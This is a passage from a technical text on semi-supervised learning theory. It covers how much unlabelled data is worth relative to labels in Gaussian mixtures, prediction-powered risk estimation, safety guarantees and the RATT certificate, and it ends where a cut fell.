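The data come from the same two-class normal mixture as the self-training examples, with equally common classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Here the standard deviation is 1 in each of $d$ directions and $\mu$ has length $s$, so $s=0.5$ corresponds to $s=2$ in those examples. The learner knows all this except $\mu$. The best classifier's error rate is $Q(s)$, which is 30.9% for $s=0.5$ and 15.9% for $s=1$.

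Țifrea and colleagues compare three kinds of learner:

- Labelled-only learning estimates $\mu$ by the average of $y_ix_i$ over the $n$ labelled examples.
- Cluster-first learning finds the line through $\mu$ and $-\mu$ from the $m$ unlabelled inputs, and uses the labels only to decide which end is which. The inputs have covariance matrix $I+\mu\mu^\top$, so they vary most along that line, and the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix estimates it.
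- Semi-supervised learning may use both samples in any way, which includes copying either of the simpler learners.

A cluster-first learner needs few labels to decide which end of the line belongs to which class. With $s=0.5$, $n=100$ labels and exactly the right line, it mixes up the ends with probability less than one in a million. It gains almost nothing from further labels, because it does not use them to improve the line.

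For $s\le1$, the minimax excess risk over all predictors is of order $e^{-s^2/2}\,d/(sn)$ for labelled-only learning and $e^{-s^2/2}\,d/(s^3m)$ for cluster-first learning. Theorem 1 of Țifrea and colleagues gives the rate for the best semi-supervised learner:

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,\min\Big\{s,\ \frac{d}{sn+s^3m}\Big\}.$$

The $s$ inside the minimum covers the case where there are too few examples to help, since even random guessing has excess risk at most of order $s$ when $s$ is small.

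Dividing the denominator by $s$ leaves $n+s^2m$. An unlabelled input therefore counts as $s^2$ labels, and one label is worth about $1/s^2$ unlabelled inputs.

### Why the two samples add up

The lower bound comes from a set of candidate means that can't be distinguished using the data. Țifrea and colleagues choose exponentially many candidates in $d$, all of length $s$ and at angles of about $\alpha$ to each other. The KL divergence between two candidates' distributions measures how much evidence one example provides for telling them apart.

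For a labelled example, the candidates' means differ by about $\alpha s$, so the divergence is of order $\alpha^2s^2$. An unlabelled input has the same distribution under $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so the lowest-order moment that depends on $\mu$ is the covariance matrix, through $\mu\mu^\top$. Moving $\mu$ by $\alpha s$ changes that matrix by about $\alpha s^2$, so the divergence is of order $\alpha^2s^4$.

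Because the examples are independent, their evidence adds up to order $\alpha^2(s^2n+s^4m)$. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, no learner can reliably pick the right candidate unless this total is at least of order $d$. The proof therefore sets $\alpha^2$ to a small multiple of $d/(s^2n+s^4m)$. A classifier that is off by an angle $\alpha$ has excess risk of about $0.2\,e^{-s^2/2}s\alpha^2$, and substituting this value of $\alpha^2$ gives the rate in the theorem.

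A simple rule achieves this rate: use the labelled-only learner if $s\le\sqrt{n/m}$ and the cluster-first learner otherwise. The rule needs to know $s$.

Up to constant factors, the theorem requires $n$ to be at least $\ln m/s^2$, so that the learner can use the labels to tell which cluster belongs to which class, and $m$ to be at least $d\ln(dm)/s^6$. One step of the proof also requires $m\ge(160/s)^2d$. The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, which Țifrea and colleagues believe a better proof would remove. They state the excess-risk rate for every $s>0$, but it can't hold uniformly for $s$ above 1. An unlabelled input would then be worth more than a labelled one, which is impossible because a learner can always ignore a label.

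### Two worked examples

When $s=0.5$, each label is worth four unlabelled inputs, so $m=10{,}000$ unlabelled inputs count as 2,500 labels. With $n=100$ labelled examples, the excess risk of semi-supervised learning is, in rate terms, $100/2{,}600$ of the labelled-only excess risk, or about 4%. It is only about 4% lower than the excess risk of cluster-first learning.

In ten dimensions, a direct calculation gives excess risks of about 2.7 percentage points for labelled-only learning, 0.16 for cluster-first learning and 0.15 for the best combination. Almost all of the improvement comes from switching from labelled-only to cluster-first learning. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this example, because $(160/s)^2d$ is about a million.

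The values $s=0.2$, $d=10$, $n=100{,}000$ and $m=10{,}000{,}000$ meet that condition, and also meet the others if their unstated constants are 1. There are again 100 unlabelled inputs for each label, but a label is now worth 25 of them, so the unlabelled sample is worth 400,000 labels. Semi-supervised learning has 20% of the excess risk of labelled-only learning and 80% of the excess risk of cluster-first learning. However, all three learners have error rates within 0.01 percentage points of the best possible rate, 42%.

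### Why no learner beats both in rate

Țifrea and colleagues divide the semi-supervised rate by the rates of the two simpler learners. Up to constants, the ratios are

$$\frac{n}{n+s^2m}\ \text{(labelled-only)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s^2m}{n+s^2m}\ \text{(cluster-first)}.$$

Semi-supervised learning could achieve a faster rate than both labelled-only learning and clustering only if both ratios tended to zero, but they always add up to 1. For a fixed $s$, beating the labelled-only rate requires $m$ to grow faster than $n$, and the second ratio then tends to 1, so clustering is just as fast. The combined evidence is never more than twice the larger of its two parts, so semi-supervised learning can improve on the better of the two simple learners only by a constant factor of about two.

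A user who still cares about a factor of two can get part of it by averaging the two estimates of $\mu$, using the weight that minimises squared error, as in the earlier calculation for estimating a risk. When the estimates are independent and at least one is unbiased, the average has half the expected squared error of either if their errors are equal. If one error is 25 times the other, the average improves on the better estimate by only 4%.

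In experiments with two-dimensional synthetic data, Țifrea and colleagues used 20 labels and 2,000 unlabelled inputs and varied $s$. The weighted average had a lower error than both simple learners over the whole range, and its gain over the better of them was largest at moderate $s$. It also had a lower error than both when they fixed $s=0.5$ and $m=7{,}000$ and varied the number of labels. With 20 labels, the theorem's condition on $n$ fails for $s$ below about 0.6 if its constant is 1, so the theorem doesn't cover part of the first experiment.

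The paper also reports experiments on ten real binary classification tasks, five from the OpenML repository and five using pairs of handwritten digits. Most had 4,000 unlabelled examples, and results were averaged over 20 draws of the labelled sample. The weighted average and self-training could both beat the two simple learners. The weighted average did so even when the rule for switching between those learners had the advantage of choosing its switching point on the test set. Self-training was sometimes better still. The paper shows the size of these gains only in plots.

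Some of the real datasets fit the two-cluster model poorly. On the musk dataset, which describes molecules, a linear classifier trained with all the labels had an error of 3.7%, compared with 27.0% for one based on a spherical normal distribution for each class. A clustering method that assumes the wrong cluster shape can go wrong however much data it has, so some of the gain on such datasets may come from labels correcting the model, an effect the theorem does not cover.

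### The exact risk in high dimensions

Rates leave out constants, but for this mixture the constants are known when the dimension grows in proportion to the samples. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derive the lowest error rate that any learner can achieve when all directions of $\mu$ are equally likely. In the notation used here, it is $Q(\sqrt q)$, where $q$ solves

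$$q=s^2\,\frac{s^2N/d}{1+s^2N/d},\qquad N=n+F(q)\,m,\qquad F(q)=\mathbb{E}\tanh(q+\sqrt q\,Z),$$

and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. $N$ is an effective number of labels, in which each unlabelled input counts as $F(q)$. The function $F$ measures how well the learner can guess a missing label. It is 0 when the guesses are no better than chance and 1 when they are certain. The equations are circular because better guesses make the unlabelled inputs more valuable, which in turn improves the guesses.

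For example, let $s=1$, $d=1{,}000$, $n=200$ and $m=800$. Solving the equations gives $F(q)\approx0.22$, so the 800 unlabelled inputs are worth about 175 labels. The error rate falls from 34.2% with the labels alone to 30.1%. With labels for all 1,000 inputs, it would be 24.0%. Clustering alone would do no better than chance, because it needs more than $d/s^4$ inputs, here 1,000, to detect the line. The unlabelled inputs help only because the labels provide a rough initial estimate of $\mu$.

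Lelarge and Miolane find such clear gains over both simpler learners only in a narrow range of noise levels, around the point where clustering starts to work. With more noise, labelled-only learning is almost optimal, and with less noise, clustering soon does about as well as using both kinds of data. They also find that the first labels help much more than later ones, and note a similar pattern for MixMatch, an image classifier whose error on CIFAR-10 was 11.1% with 250 labels and 6.2% with 4,000.

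The best learner averages over all plausible values of $\mu$, which is hard to compute. *Analysis of High-dimensional Gaussian Labeled-unlabeled Mixture Model via Message-passing Algorithm* (Gu and Obuchi, 2024) shows that maximum likelihood with a well-chosen penalty on large parameters achieves nearly the same error, especially with many unlabelled inputs. The analysis also covers classes of unequal size.

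### Labels with less than full confidence

An expert may say that a scan shows a tumour with probability 0.9 instead of giving a definite label. Léger and Couillet (2024), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling*, extend the exact formula to this case. They find that a label with confidence $\kappa$ is worth approximately

$$(2\kappa-1)^2+\big[1-(2\kappa-1)^2\big]F(q)$$

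certain labels. The relative error of this approximation is at most 7%. The first part is 0.64 for 90% confidence and 0.25 for 75%. In effect, 100 labels with 90% confidence are worth 64 certain labels and 36 unlabelled inputs.

To match 100 certain labels in a sample of 1,000, a user would need about 156 labels at 90% confidence or 400 at 75%. Below about 66% confidence, even labelling the whole sample would not be enough. Simulations with 200 features agreed well with this rule. (Anyone applying the paper's formulas should read its $c$ as the number of examples divided by the number of features, although the paper defines it the other way round.)

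The probabilities have to add information from outside the two samples, such as an expert's judgement. A pseudo-label that the learner computes from those samples does not qualify, because $F(q)$ already includes that information.

Léger and Couillet point out that $F(q)$ depends only on the final error rate. A label is worth about 17 unlabelled inputs when the best achievable error is 40%, and about one when it is 2.3%.

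### When the shape of the clusters is unknown

So few unlabelled examples can replace a labelled one partly because the learner knows that the clusters are round, equally large and symmetric about the origin. *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data* (McLachlan and Ahfock, 2020) reports older results for a learner that has to estimate the means, the shared covariance matrix and the class shares. The last column of the table converts its figures for equally common classes. The column before it gives the large-sample value of $1/F(q)$, where $q=s^2$. This value is also the Fisher information about the direction of $\mu$ in a labelled example divided by that in an unlabelled example.

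| Distance $s$ | Lowest possible error | Inputs per label, rate formula $1/s^2$ | Inputs per label, known shape | Inputs per label, unknown shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 4 | 4.9 | 196 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | – | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.3% | – | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At $s=0.5$, replacing one label takes 40 times as many unlabelled inputs when the shape of the noise is unknown. If the noise is known to be round, a direction in which the inputs vary more must be the direction of $\mu$. If the noise may be elongated, it could be the source of the extra variation, so the learner has to rely on subtler features of the distribution. With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the unlabelled sample would replace about 51 labels if the shape is unknown, compared with 2,500 if the noise is known to be round. The difference is much smaller when the clusters are well separated.

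*Sharp Dimension-Dependent Rates for Gaussian Mixtures with an Unknown Common Covariance* (2026) shows that an unknown covariance matrix can also slow estimation from unlabelled data. For mixtures of at most two components, with $d$ growing like $\sqrt m$, the worst-case error in recovering the components falls as $m^{-1/16}$, compared with $m^{-1/8}$ when the covariance is known. Halving the error then takes about 65,000 times as many inputs, rather than 256 times. The worst case includes components that nearly coincide, so these figures are too pessimistic for clearly separated classes.

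For several classes with isotropic noise, *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* bounds the squared error of the estimated means by a constant times $1/(n+m^{1/4})$. In this bound, 10,000 unlabelled inputs count as ten labels, but it is an upper bound for one method, so far fewer may be enough. The paper's claim to improve on every labelled-only classifier relies on a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is for the worst class means. For two classes at a fixed distance, the labelled-only excess risk falls faster, as $1/n$.

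### A gain in computing time

*Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) studies two round clusters whose means differ in only $k$ of $d$ features. Finding those features takes at least about $2k\ln d/s^2$ labels or, for $s\le1$, $2k\ln d/s^4$ unlabelled inputs. The ratio is again $1/s^2$, here with explicit constants. For $s$ above 1, the two limits coincide, so an unlabelled input never counts for more than a label. The information from labelled and unlabelled examples is again additive.

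The unlabelled limit does not account for computing time. Under a widely used conjecture about which problems are computationally hard, every fast algorithm that uses only unlabelled data needs on the order of $k^2$ inputs instead of $k$. Azar and Nadler use the labels to discard most of the irrelevant features, then use the unlabelled data to find the direction of greatest variation among the remaining features. For some sample sizes, this fast method provably approaches the best possible error. No method that uses only labelled data can do so at those sizes and, if the conjecture holds, neither can any fast method that uses only unlabelled data.

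If $k=d^{0.4}$ and the number of unlabelled inputs grows like $k^{1.5}$, their method needs a third fewer labels than learning from labelled data alone. In simulations with 200 labels and 100,000 features, of which 100 mattered, it came close to the lowest possible error of 4.2%, while methods that used only one kind of data had much higher errors. These results are consistent with the theorem of Țifrea and colleagues, which covers means without such structure and ignores computing time. It is still unknown whether semi-supervised learning can also beat both simpler learners in error rate when computing time is unlimited.

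### When a missing label is informative

All these exchange rates assume that the examples to be labelled are chosen at random. When experts leave the difficult cases unlabelled, as they often do, a missing label suggests that the input lies near the boundary between the classes. *An Apparent Paradox* (2019) shows that, for two normal classes with a shared covariance matrix, a partly labelled sample of this kind can contain more information about the boundary than the same sample fully labelled. To use that information, the learner needs a model of how difficulty affects the chance that a label is missing. McLachlan and Ahfock describe one in which this chance depends on how uncertain the class is, given the input.

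## Correcting and certifying predictions with a small labelled sample

When a model supplies the missing labels, its mistakes bias the estimated risk by $\Delta(h)$. The bounds so far add a penalty for this bias. With a small labelled sample, the user can instead measure the bias by comparing the true loss with the model-labelled loss on each labelled input.

### Measuring the bias

Fix a hypothesis $h$ and a labelling model $q$ before drawing the samples. Write $L=\ell(h(X),Y)$ for the true loss and $F=\ell_q(h,X)$ for the model-labelled loss. The prediction-powered estimate of the risk is

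$$\hat R_{\text{PP}}(h)=\frac1m\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+m}F_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-F_i).$$

The first average uses the unlabelled inputs, and the second corrects it with the labelled ones. The estimate comes from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the short proof that it is unbiased. All inputs come from the same distribution, so $F$ has the same expectation in both averages and cancels:

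$$\mathbb{E}\hat R_{\text{PP}}(h)=\mathbb{E}F+\mathbb{E}L-\mathbb{E}F=R(h).$$

This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model doesn't make the estimate more precise. When every email is spam with probability 0.8, a model predicts 0.9, and the filter marks everything as spam, the model-labelled loss is 0.1 for every email. It therefore cancels, and the estimate is just the average labelled loss. The model improves precision only if its predictions help identify which emails the filter is more likely to get wrong.

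A weight $w$ controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

$$\hat R_w(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL_i+w\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+m}F_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nF_i\right).$$

The bracket has expectation zero, so the estimate is unbiased for every fixed $w$. Setting $w=0$ gives the labelled-only average and $w=1$ gives $\hat R_{\text{PP}}$. Let $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_F$ be the standard deviations of the two losses and $\rho$ their correlation. The samples are independent, so the variance is

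$$\frac{\sigma_L^2-2w\rho\,\sigma_L\sigma_F+w^2\sigma_F^2}{n}+\frac{w^2\sigma_F^2}{m}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it gives the smallest variance:

$$w^*=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_L}{\sigma_F(1+n/m)},\qquad \frac{\sigma_L^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/m}\right).$$

The table shows what this means for $n=100$ and $m=10{,}000$. The last column assumes that the two losses have equal variances.

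| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance relative to labelled-only | Equivalent number of labels, best weight | Equivalent number of labels, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 37% | 273 | 244 |
| 0.95 | 11% | 940 | 909 |

The best weight is never worse than ignoring the unlabelled data, but the uncorrected choice $w=1$ is worse when the model is weak. This weighting does not require a guess at $\Delta$, unlike the earlier weighted average, which accepted some bias in exchange for lower variance.

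It does require $\rho$ and the two variances. A user can estimate them from the labelled sample, and in large samples the estimation error hardly matters. In small samples, the estimated weight depends on the same labels as the correction, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use $w=1$ when they need a finite-sample guarantee, unless they have extra labelled data for choosing the weight.

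### Why the rate stays the same

Kim, Wasserman and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised U-statistics*, consider the ideal case in which the model knows the expected loss at every input, $F=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X]$. If all $n+m$ inputs enter the model-labelled average, the variance is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid X)\big]+\frac1{n+m}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[L\mid X]\big).$$

More unlabelled inputs shrink only the second term. The first comes from the part of the loss that cannot be predicted from the input, and only more labels reduce it, so the error of the estimate still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, with a smaller constant. Kim and colleagues prove a matching minimax lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The exception is a task in which the input determines the label and the model has learned the rule.

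For the 0–1 loss with two classes, the possible gain has a simple limit. The best possible classifier is wrong with probability at most 1/2 at every input. If its overall error rate is $r$, the variance of $\mathbb{E}[L\mid X]$ is then at most $r/2-r^2$, while the variance of $L$ is $r(1-r)$. Dividing gives

$$\rho^2\le\frac{1-2r}{2(1-r)}<\frac12.$$

Even unlimited unlabelled data and a perfect labelling model can at most double the effective number of labels here. A correlation of 0.8 means that the classifier is wrong more often than right on some inputs, so predicting the other class there would improve it. The gain of 173 labels in the table is therefore realistic for checking an old filter with a much better model, but not for checking a filter that is already as good as the model.

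### When the model has seen the labels

Suppose the labelling model has memorised the 100 labelled emails. On those emails $F_i=L_i$, so the correction is zero. If the filter's true risk is 0.2 and its model-labelled risk is 0.1, the estimate will be about 0.1. The usual formula for the standard error gives about 0.003, because the correction shows no variation across the labelled emails. The user would report a figure that looks precise but is wrong by about 10 percentage points.

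Cross-fitting avoids this without permanently setting labels aside. The user divides the labelled sample into, say, five parts and trains five models, each without one of the parts. Each model's correction uses only the part left out of its training, and the final estimate is the average of the five corrected estimates. Each estimate is unbiased, but the five are not independent, because their training samples overlap.

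Kim and colleagues find a trade-off between cross-fitting and a single split, in which one part of the labels trains the model and the other corrects it. Cross-fitting uses the labels more efficiently, but with a single split, their guarantee that the estimate is close to normally distributed does not depend on how well the model predicts. A user who needs a reliable confidence interval from a poor model may therefore prefer the single split.

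If the user used the same labels to choose the hypothesis $h$, the estimate also needs a union bound or another allowance for that choice, as the labelled-only estimate does.

### What no estimator can beat

Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, ask how much unlabelled data can improve the estimate of any parameter, such as a mean or a regression coefficient. Their answer uses the influence function $\varphi$, which describes how much a single example shifts the estimate in a large sample. If $\varphi$ belongs to the best labelled-only estimator, that estimator has variance $\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)/n$. With both samples, the lowest possible variance is

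$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)-\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi\mid X]\big)\Big),\qquad\gamma=\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

For a risk, $\varphi=L-R(h)$, and the bound equals the variance of the tuned estimate with $F=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X]$, because $\gamma=1/(1+n/m)$. The reweighted estimate in the example with short and long emails also attains the bound, so no standard estimator can do better there without further assumptions.

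The bound applies to estimators that behave like averages in large samples, and it assumes separate models for $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$. A joint model such as naive Bayes, whose parameters appear in both, can therefore gain more than the bound allows if the model is correct.

The formula also covers the earlier case of logistic regression, where unlabelled inputs carried no information about the coefficients. If the model is correct, $\mathbb{E}[\varphi\mid X]=0$, so the formula subtracts nothing. The same holds for any parameter that depends only on $P(Y\mid X)$.

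This appeared to contradict simulations in which prediction-powered inference improved correctly specified regressions. Xu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the simulated predictions, which were made by adding noise to the true labels and so contained information about the labels that the inputs did not. The advantage disappeared when the predictions came from an independently trained model.

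For parameters that can benefit, they give two methods. The "safe" estimator regresses each labelled example's influence on the estimate against the predictions of one or more models, then uses the unlabelled inputs to correct for chance differences between the labelled and unlabelled samples. In large samples, its variance is never higher than that of the estimator it starts from, however poor the models are. When the parameter is a risk and there is a single labelling model, the safe estimator is the tuned estimate $\hat R_{w^*}$ with an estimated weight.

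Their "efficient" estimator attains the bound by learning $\mathbb{E}[\varphi\mid X]$ with an increasingly flexible regression. The theorem requires this function to have more derivatives than the input has dimensions. For an image with thousands of pixels, this is a strong assumption that we cannot confirm from the data.

### Rewriting the training loss

The same correction can reduce the variance of a training loss without any labelling model. Let $\theta_i$ be the share of class $i$, which the user must know or estimate. Score every input as if its label were $j$, and let $R_{ij}$ be the expected loss on class $i$ and $R_{Uj}$ the expected loss over all inputs. Since the input distribution is a mixture of the classes, $R_{Uj}=\sum_i\theta_iR_{ij}$. The difference between the two sample estimates of this quantity,

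$$T_j=\hat R_{Uj}-\sum_i\theta_i\hat R_{ij},$$

therefore has expectation zero. A learner can add $c_jT_j$ to the labelled training loss for every class $j$ and any fixed $c_j$ without introducing a bias. The loss for a fixed label takes the place of the model-labelled loss $F$.

For two classes, du Plessis and colleagues (2014) used this identity to learn from only positive and unlabelled examples. Setting $c_j=1$ for the negative class makes the loss on labelled negatives cancel. Sakai and colleagues (2017) mixed this loss with the labelled-only one and called the method PNU learning. In *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026) let all the $c_j$ vary at once and derive the values that minimise the variance, for any number of classes.

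With two equally common classes, 30 labelled examples of each and 1,000 unlabelled examples, their method reduced the variance of the log-loss to 88.3% of the labelled-only variance, compared with 95.3% for PNU learning. Achieving the same reductions with labelled data alone would take about 13% and 5% more labels, respectively. For the 0–1 loss, the two methods are equivalent, because a prediction's losses under the two possible labels always add up to 1.

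How much there is to gain depends on the balance of the labelled sample. Write $v_i=\theta_i^2/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of labels from class $i$. If the 0–1 loss has the same variance in both classes, their formulas give a relative reduction of

$$\left(\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2$$

for unlimited unlabelled data. This is zero for equally common classes with equally many labels. If one class makes up 30% of the population but half of the labelled sample, it is 48%.

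They also prove that lower variance gives a smaller upper bound on the excess risk within the hypothesis class. The bound's leading term is proportional to the largest standard deviation of the estimated risk over a finite cover of the class, so it still falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound has no mismatch penalty, but the theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and fixed $c_j$. In the version tested below, the learner updates the $c_j$ during training.

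The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 30 labelled examples per class.

| Task | Labelled-only | Risk rewriting | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold (Adult) | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| Credit default | 78.6 | 78.9 | 66.3 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

The gains are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which are one to three points. The main benefit is avoiding large losses, such as the 12-point drop from pseudo-labels on credit default. Pseudo-labels did better on the digits, whose images form clear clusters.

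The comparison is less clean than the theory in two ways. Hirose and colleagues set negative values of the rewritten class losses to zero to prevent overfitting, so the training loss in these experiments was no longer unbiased. The validation set also had 60 examples, as many as the training set had labels.

### Guarantees of never doing worse

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate on a particular sample. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, ask for a much stronger kind of safety. They compare the labelled-only and semi-supervised classifiers by their training loss on all $n+m$ examples with the true labels. The semi-supervised classifier is safe if its loss is no higher than the labelled-only classifier's under every possible labelling of the unlabelled inputs, since the true labelling is one of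 them.

They study linear classifiers that give each input a score $s$ and incur a loss $\phi(ys)$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Logistic regression and support vector machines are examples, and in both $\phi$ never increases as the score moves further in the right direction. For such losses, no semi-supervised classifier can be both safe and better for at least one labelling.

The proof uses the fact that changing an input's score cannot reduce the loss for both possible labels. For example, if the new classifier raises an email's score from 1 to 2, the logistic loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 if the email is spam but rises from 1.31 to 2.13 if it isn't. We can therefore give every unlabelled input whose score changes a label for which the new classifier is no better. The new classifier is strictly worse on the labelled data, where the old one was the unique minimiser of the loss, so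 its total loss is higher.

Some losses, such as the quadratic loss $(1-ys)^2$, rise again when a score with the correct sign becomes too large. Reducing a score from 3 to 2 lowers the quadratic loss from 4 to 1 if the label is $1$ and from 16 to 9 if it is $-1$, so the change helps whatever the label is. Krijthe and Loog prove that a safe improvement exists if every unlabelled input has a labelled-only score above 1 in absolute value, though this condition is not necessary. The improvement may do little for classification, since scores of 3 and 2 lead to the same prediction.

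They also find that if every unlabelled input receives the labelled-only classifier's own probabilities as a soft label, retraining logistic regression returns the same classifier. The labelled-only classifier is therefore a fixed point, and a round of soft self-training from it changes nothing unless the learner sharpens the probabilities or alters them in some other way.

The negative theorem has limited implications for ordinary use, because the labelling that defeats the new classifier may be extremely unlikely, and a link assumption can rule it out. For example, Li and Zhou's safe support vector machine (2015) has an accuracy guarantee that holds if the true labelling matches one of the low-density boundaries that the algorithm finds.

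For generative models, Loog had already found a positive result. Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, chooses the parameters that maximise the improvement in log-likelihood over the labelled-only parameters, under the least favourable soft labelling $u$ of the unlabelled inputs:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_u\,\big[\ln p(\text{all data}\mid\theta,u)-\ln p(\text{all data}\mid\hat\theta_{\text{labelled}},u)\big].$$

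Keeping the labelled-only parameters makes the bracket zero, so the maximum cannot be negative. The new parameters therefore have at least as high a log-likelihood as the old ones on the full training set with its true labels.

For linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution with a shared covariance matrix, Loog argues that the improvement is essentially always strict. To see where the improvement can come from, suppose the 100 labelled emails average 10 lines and the 10,000 unlabelled ones average 14. A model fitted to all the emails must have an overall mean of about 14, whatever the missing labels are. The labelled-only model has a mean of 10, so no choice of the missing labels could have produced it.

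Both criteria use the same $n+m$ examples and the same worst-case labellings. Krijthe and Loog's margin losses measure how well the scores match the labels. Loog's likelihood also rewards a better description of the inputs, and that part can improve for every labelling. As the pregnancy example showed, a better fit to the inputs can go with a higher error rate. Loog's experiments found lower error rates on independent test sets, but neither guarantee covers the error rate or new inputs. The guarantee for Xu and colleagues' "safe" estimator is weaker in another respect, since it ensures only that the variance is no higher in large samples, and the estimator may still do worse on the sample at hand.

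### Certifying one classifier through another

A user who has already trained a classifier may only want a reliable upper limit on its risk. Unlabelled data can transfer such a limit from one classifier to another, because the 0–1 risks of two classifiers differ by at most their disagreement rate, as with the two spam filters earlier:

$$R(f)\le R(g)+\Pr\big(f(X)\ne g(X)\big).$$

Suppose held-out labels show with 95% confidence that $g$ has a risk of at most 5%, and $f$ disagrees with $g$ on 2% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the disagreement rate, also at 95% confidence, so the risk of $f$ is at most about 8.2% with a combined confidence of 90%. An exact binomial limit is tighter for such a low disagreement rate and gives about 7.2%.

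The 5% certificate for $g$ takes 59 held-out labels if $g$ makes no mistakes on them. The user can then train $f$ on all the labels, including those 59, because the inequality holds for any $f$. But the 10,000 inputs must not have been used to produce either classifier.

Kääriäinen applies this idea to cross-validation as well as to the version-space method described earlier. Cross-validation tests each of several classifiers on labels it has not seen, which gives an error bound for a classifier chosen from them at random. Combining this bound with the random classifier's average disagreement with the classifier trained on all the labels gives a bound for the latter. Experiments with support vector machines on the MNIST digits suggested that this second bound may be tight enough for practical use.

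A disagreement certificate cannot show that $f$ is better than $g$. Suppose $g$ has a risk of 5% and $f$ corrects two-fifths of its mistakes without adding any. The true risk of $f$ is then 3%, but $f$ and $g$ disagree on 2% of inputs, so the bound is at least 5% + 2% = 7%. The method works best when $f$ rarely disagrees with a classifier the user has already tested.

### Training on random labels

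Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, use unlabelled data to certify a classifier without any held-out labels. For two classes, the method has three steps:

1. Give each of $m$ new unlabelled inputs a label by coin toss.
2. Train on these inputs together with the $n$ correctly labelled examples.
3. Compare the training error on the correct labels, $e_S$, with the training error on the random ones, $e_U$.

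About half of the random labels are wrong. Apart from sampling error, a learner that minimises the training error fits the wrong labels in its training set at least as well as wrong labels it has never seen. With two classes, agreeing with a new wrong label is the same as making a mistake, so the true risk is at most the fraction of wrong training labels that the classifier has fitted.

Nobody knows which of the random labels are wrong, but that isn't necessary. The error $e_U$ is roughly the average of the errors on the correct and the wrong half, and the error on the correct half is close to $e_S$. The error on the wrong half is therefore about $2e_U-e_S$. This leads to their Theorem 1, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

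$$R(f)\le e_S+1-2e_U+\Big(\sqrt2\,e_U+2+\frac{m}{2n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 correctly labelled and 10,000 randomly labelled examples has an error of 2% on the former and 46% on the latter. The first terms of the bound give 10%, and the last term adds 5.8 points for $\delta=0.05$. The size of the hypothesis class does not appear in the bound. But if the classifier fits every random label, its error on them, $e_U$, is zero and the bound exceeds 1.

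The theorem covers exact minimisation of the 0–1 training error. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear models trained by gradient descent, provided that removing one example changes the predictions little. For deep networks they assume the key step, that the network fits the wrong labels in its training set at least as well as unseen wrong labels, up to a term of order $1/\sqrt m$. This assumption is plausible because networks can memorise their training data.

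In practice, networks tend to learn correct labels before random ones, so stopping early keeps $e_U$ high. For a BERT language model classifying film reviews, the method predicted 79.8% accuracy, and the true accuracy was 88.0%. The best accuracy without the random labels was 92.5%, so obtaining the certificate lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

The table gives the results for ten classes as percentages. The predicted accuracies leave out the sampling term, which is 30.7 percentage points at 90% confidence. The last column subtracts it.

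| Data and network | Test accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Predicted accuracy minus the sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 97.4 | 93.1 | 62.4 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 98.8 | 96.8 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 54.2 | 48.4 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 88.9 | 76.4 | 45.7 |

The predictions track the test accuracy well, but the last column gives the figures that the theorem would guarantee. More classes also make the bound more sensitive to how well the network fits the random labels. With ten classes, each percentage point of fit adds ten points to the bound.

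The method suits large labelled samples, since the theorem assumes fewer examples with random labels ($m$) than with true labels ($n$). With 500 labelled examples and almost as many random labels, the sampling term alone is about 0.29 for two classes. Holding out 100 of the 500 labelled examples instead would give a sampling term of 0.12. Garg and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general replacement for held-out data.

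### Choosing a setting with a guaranteed risk

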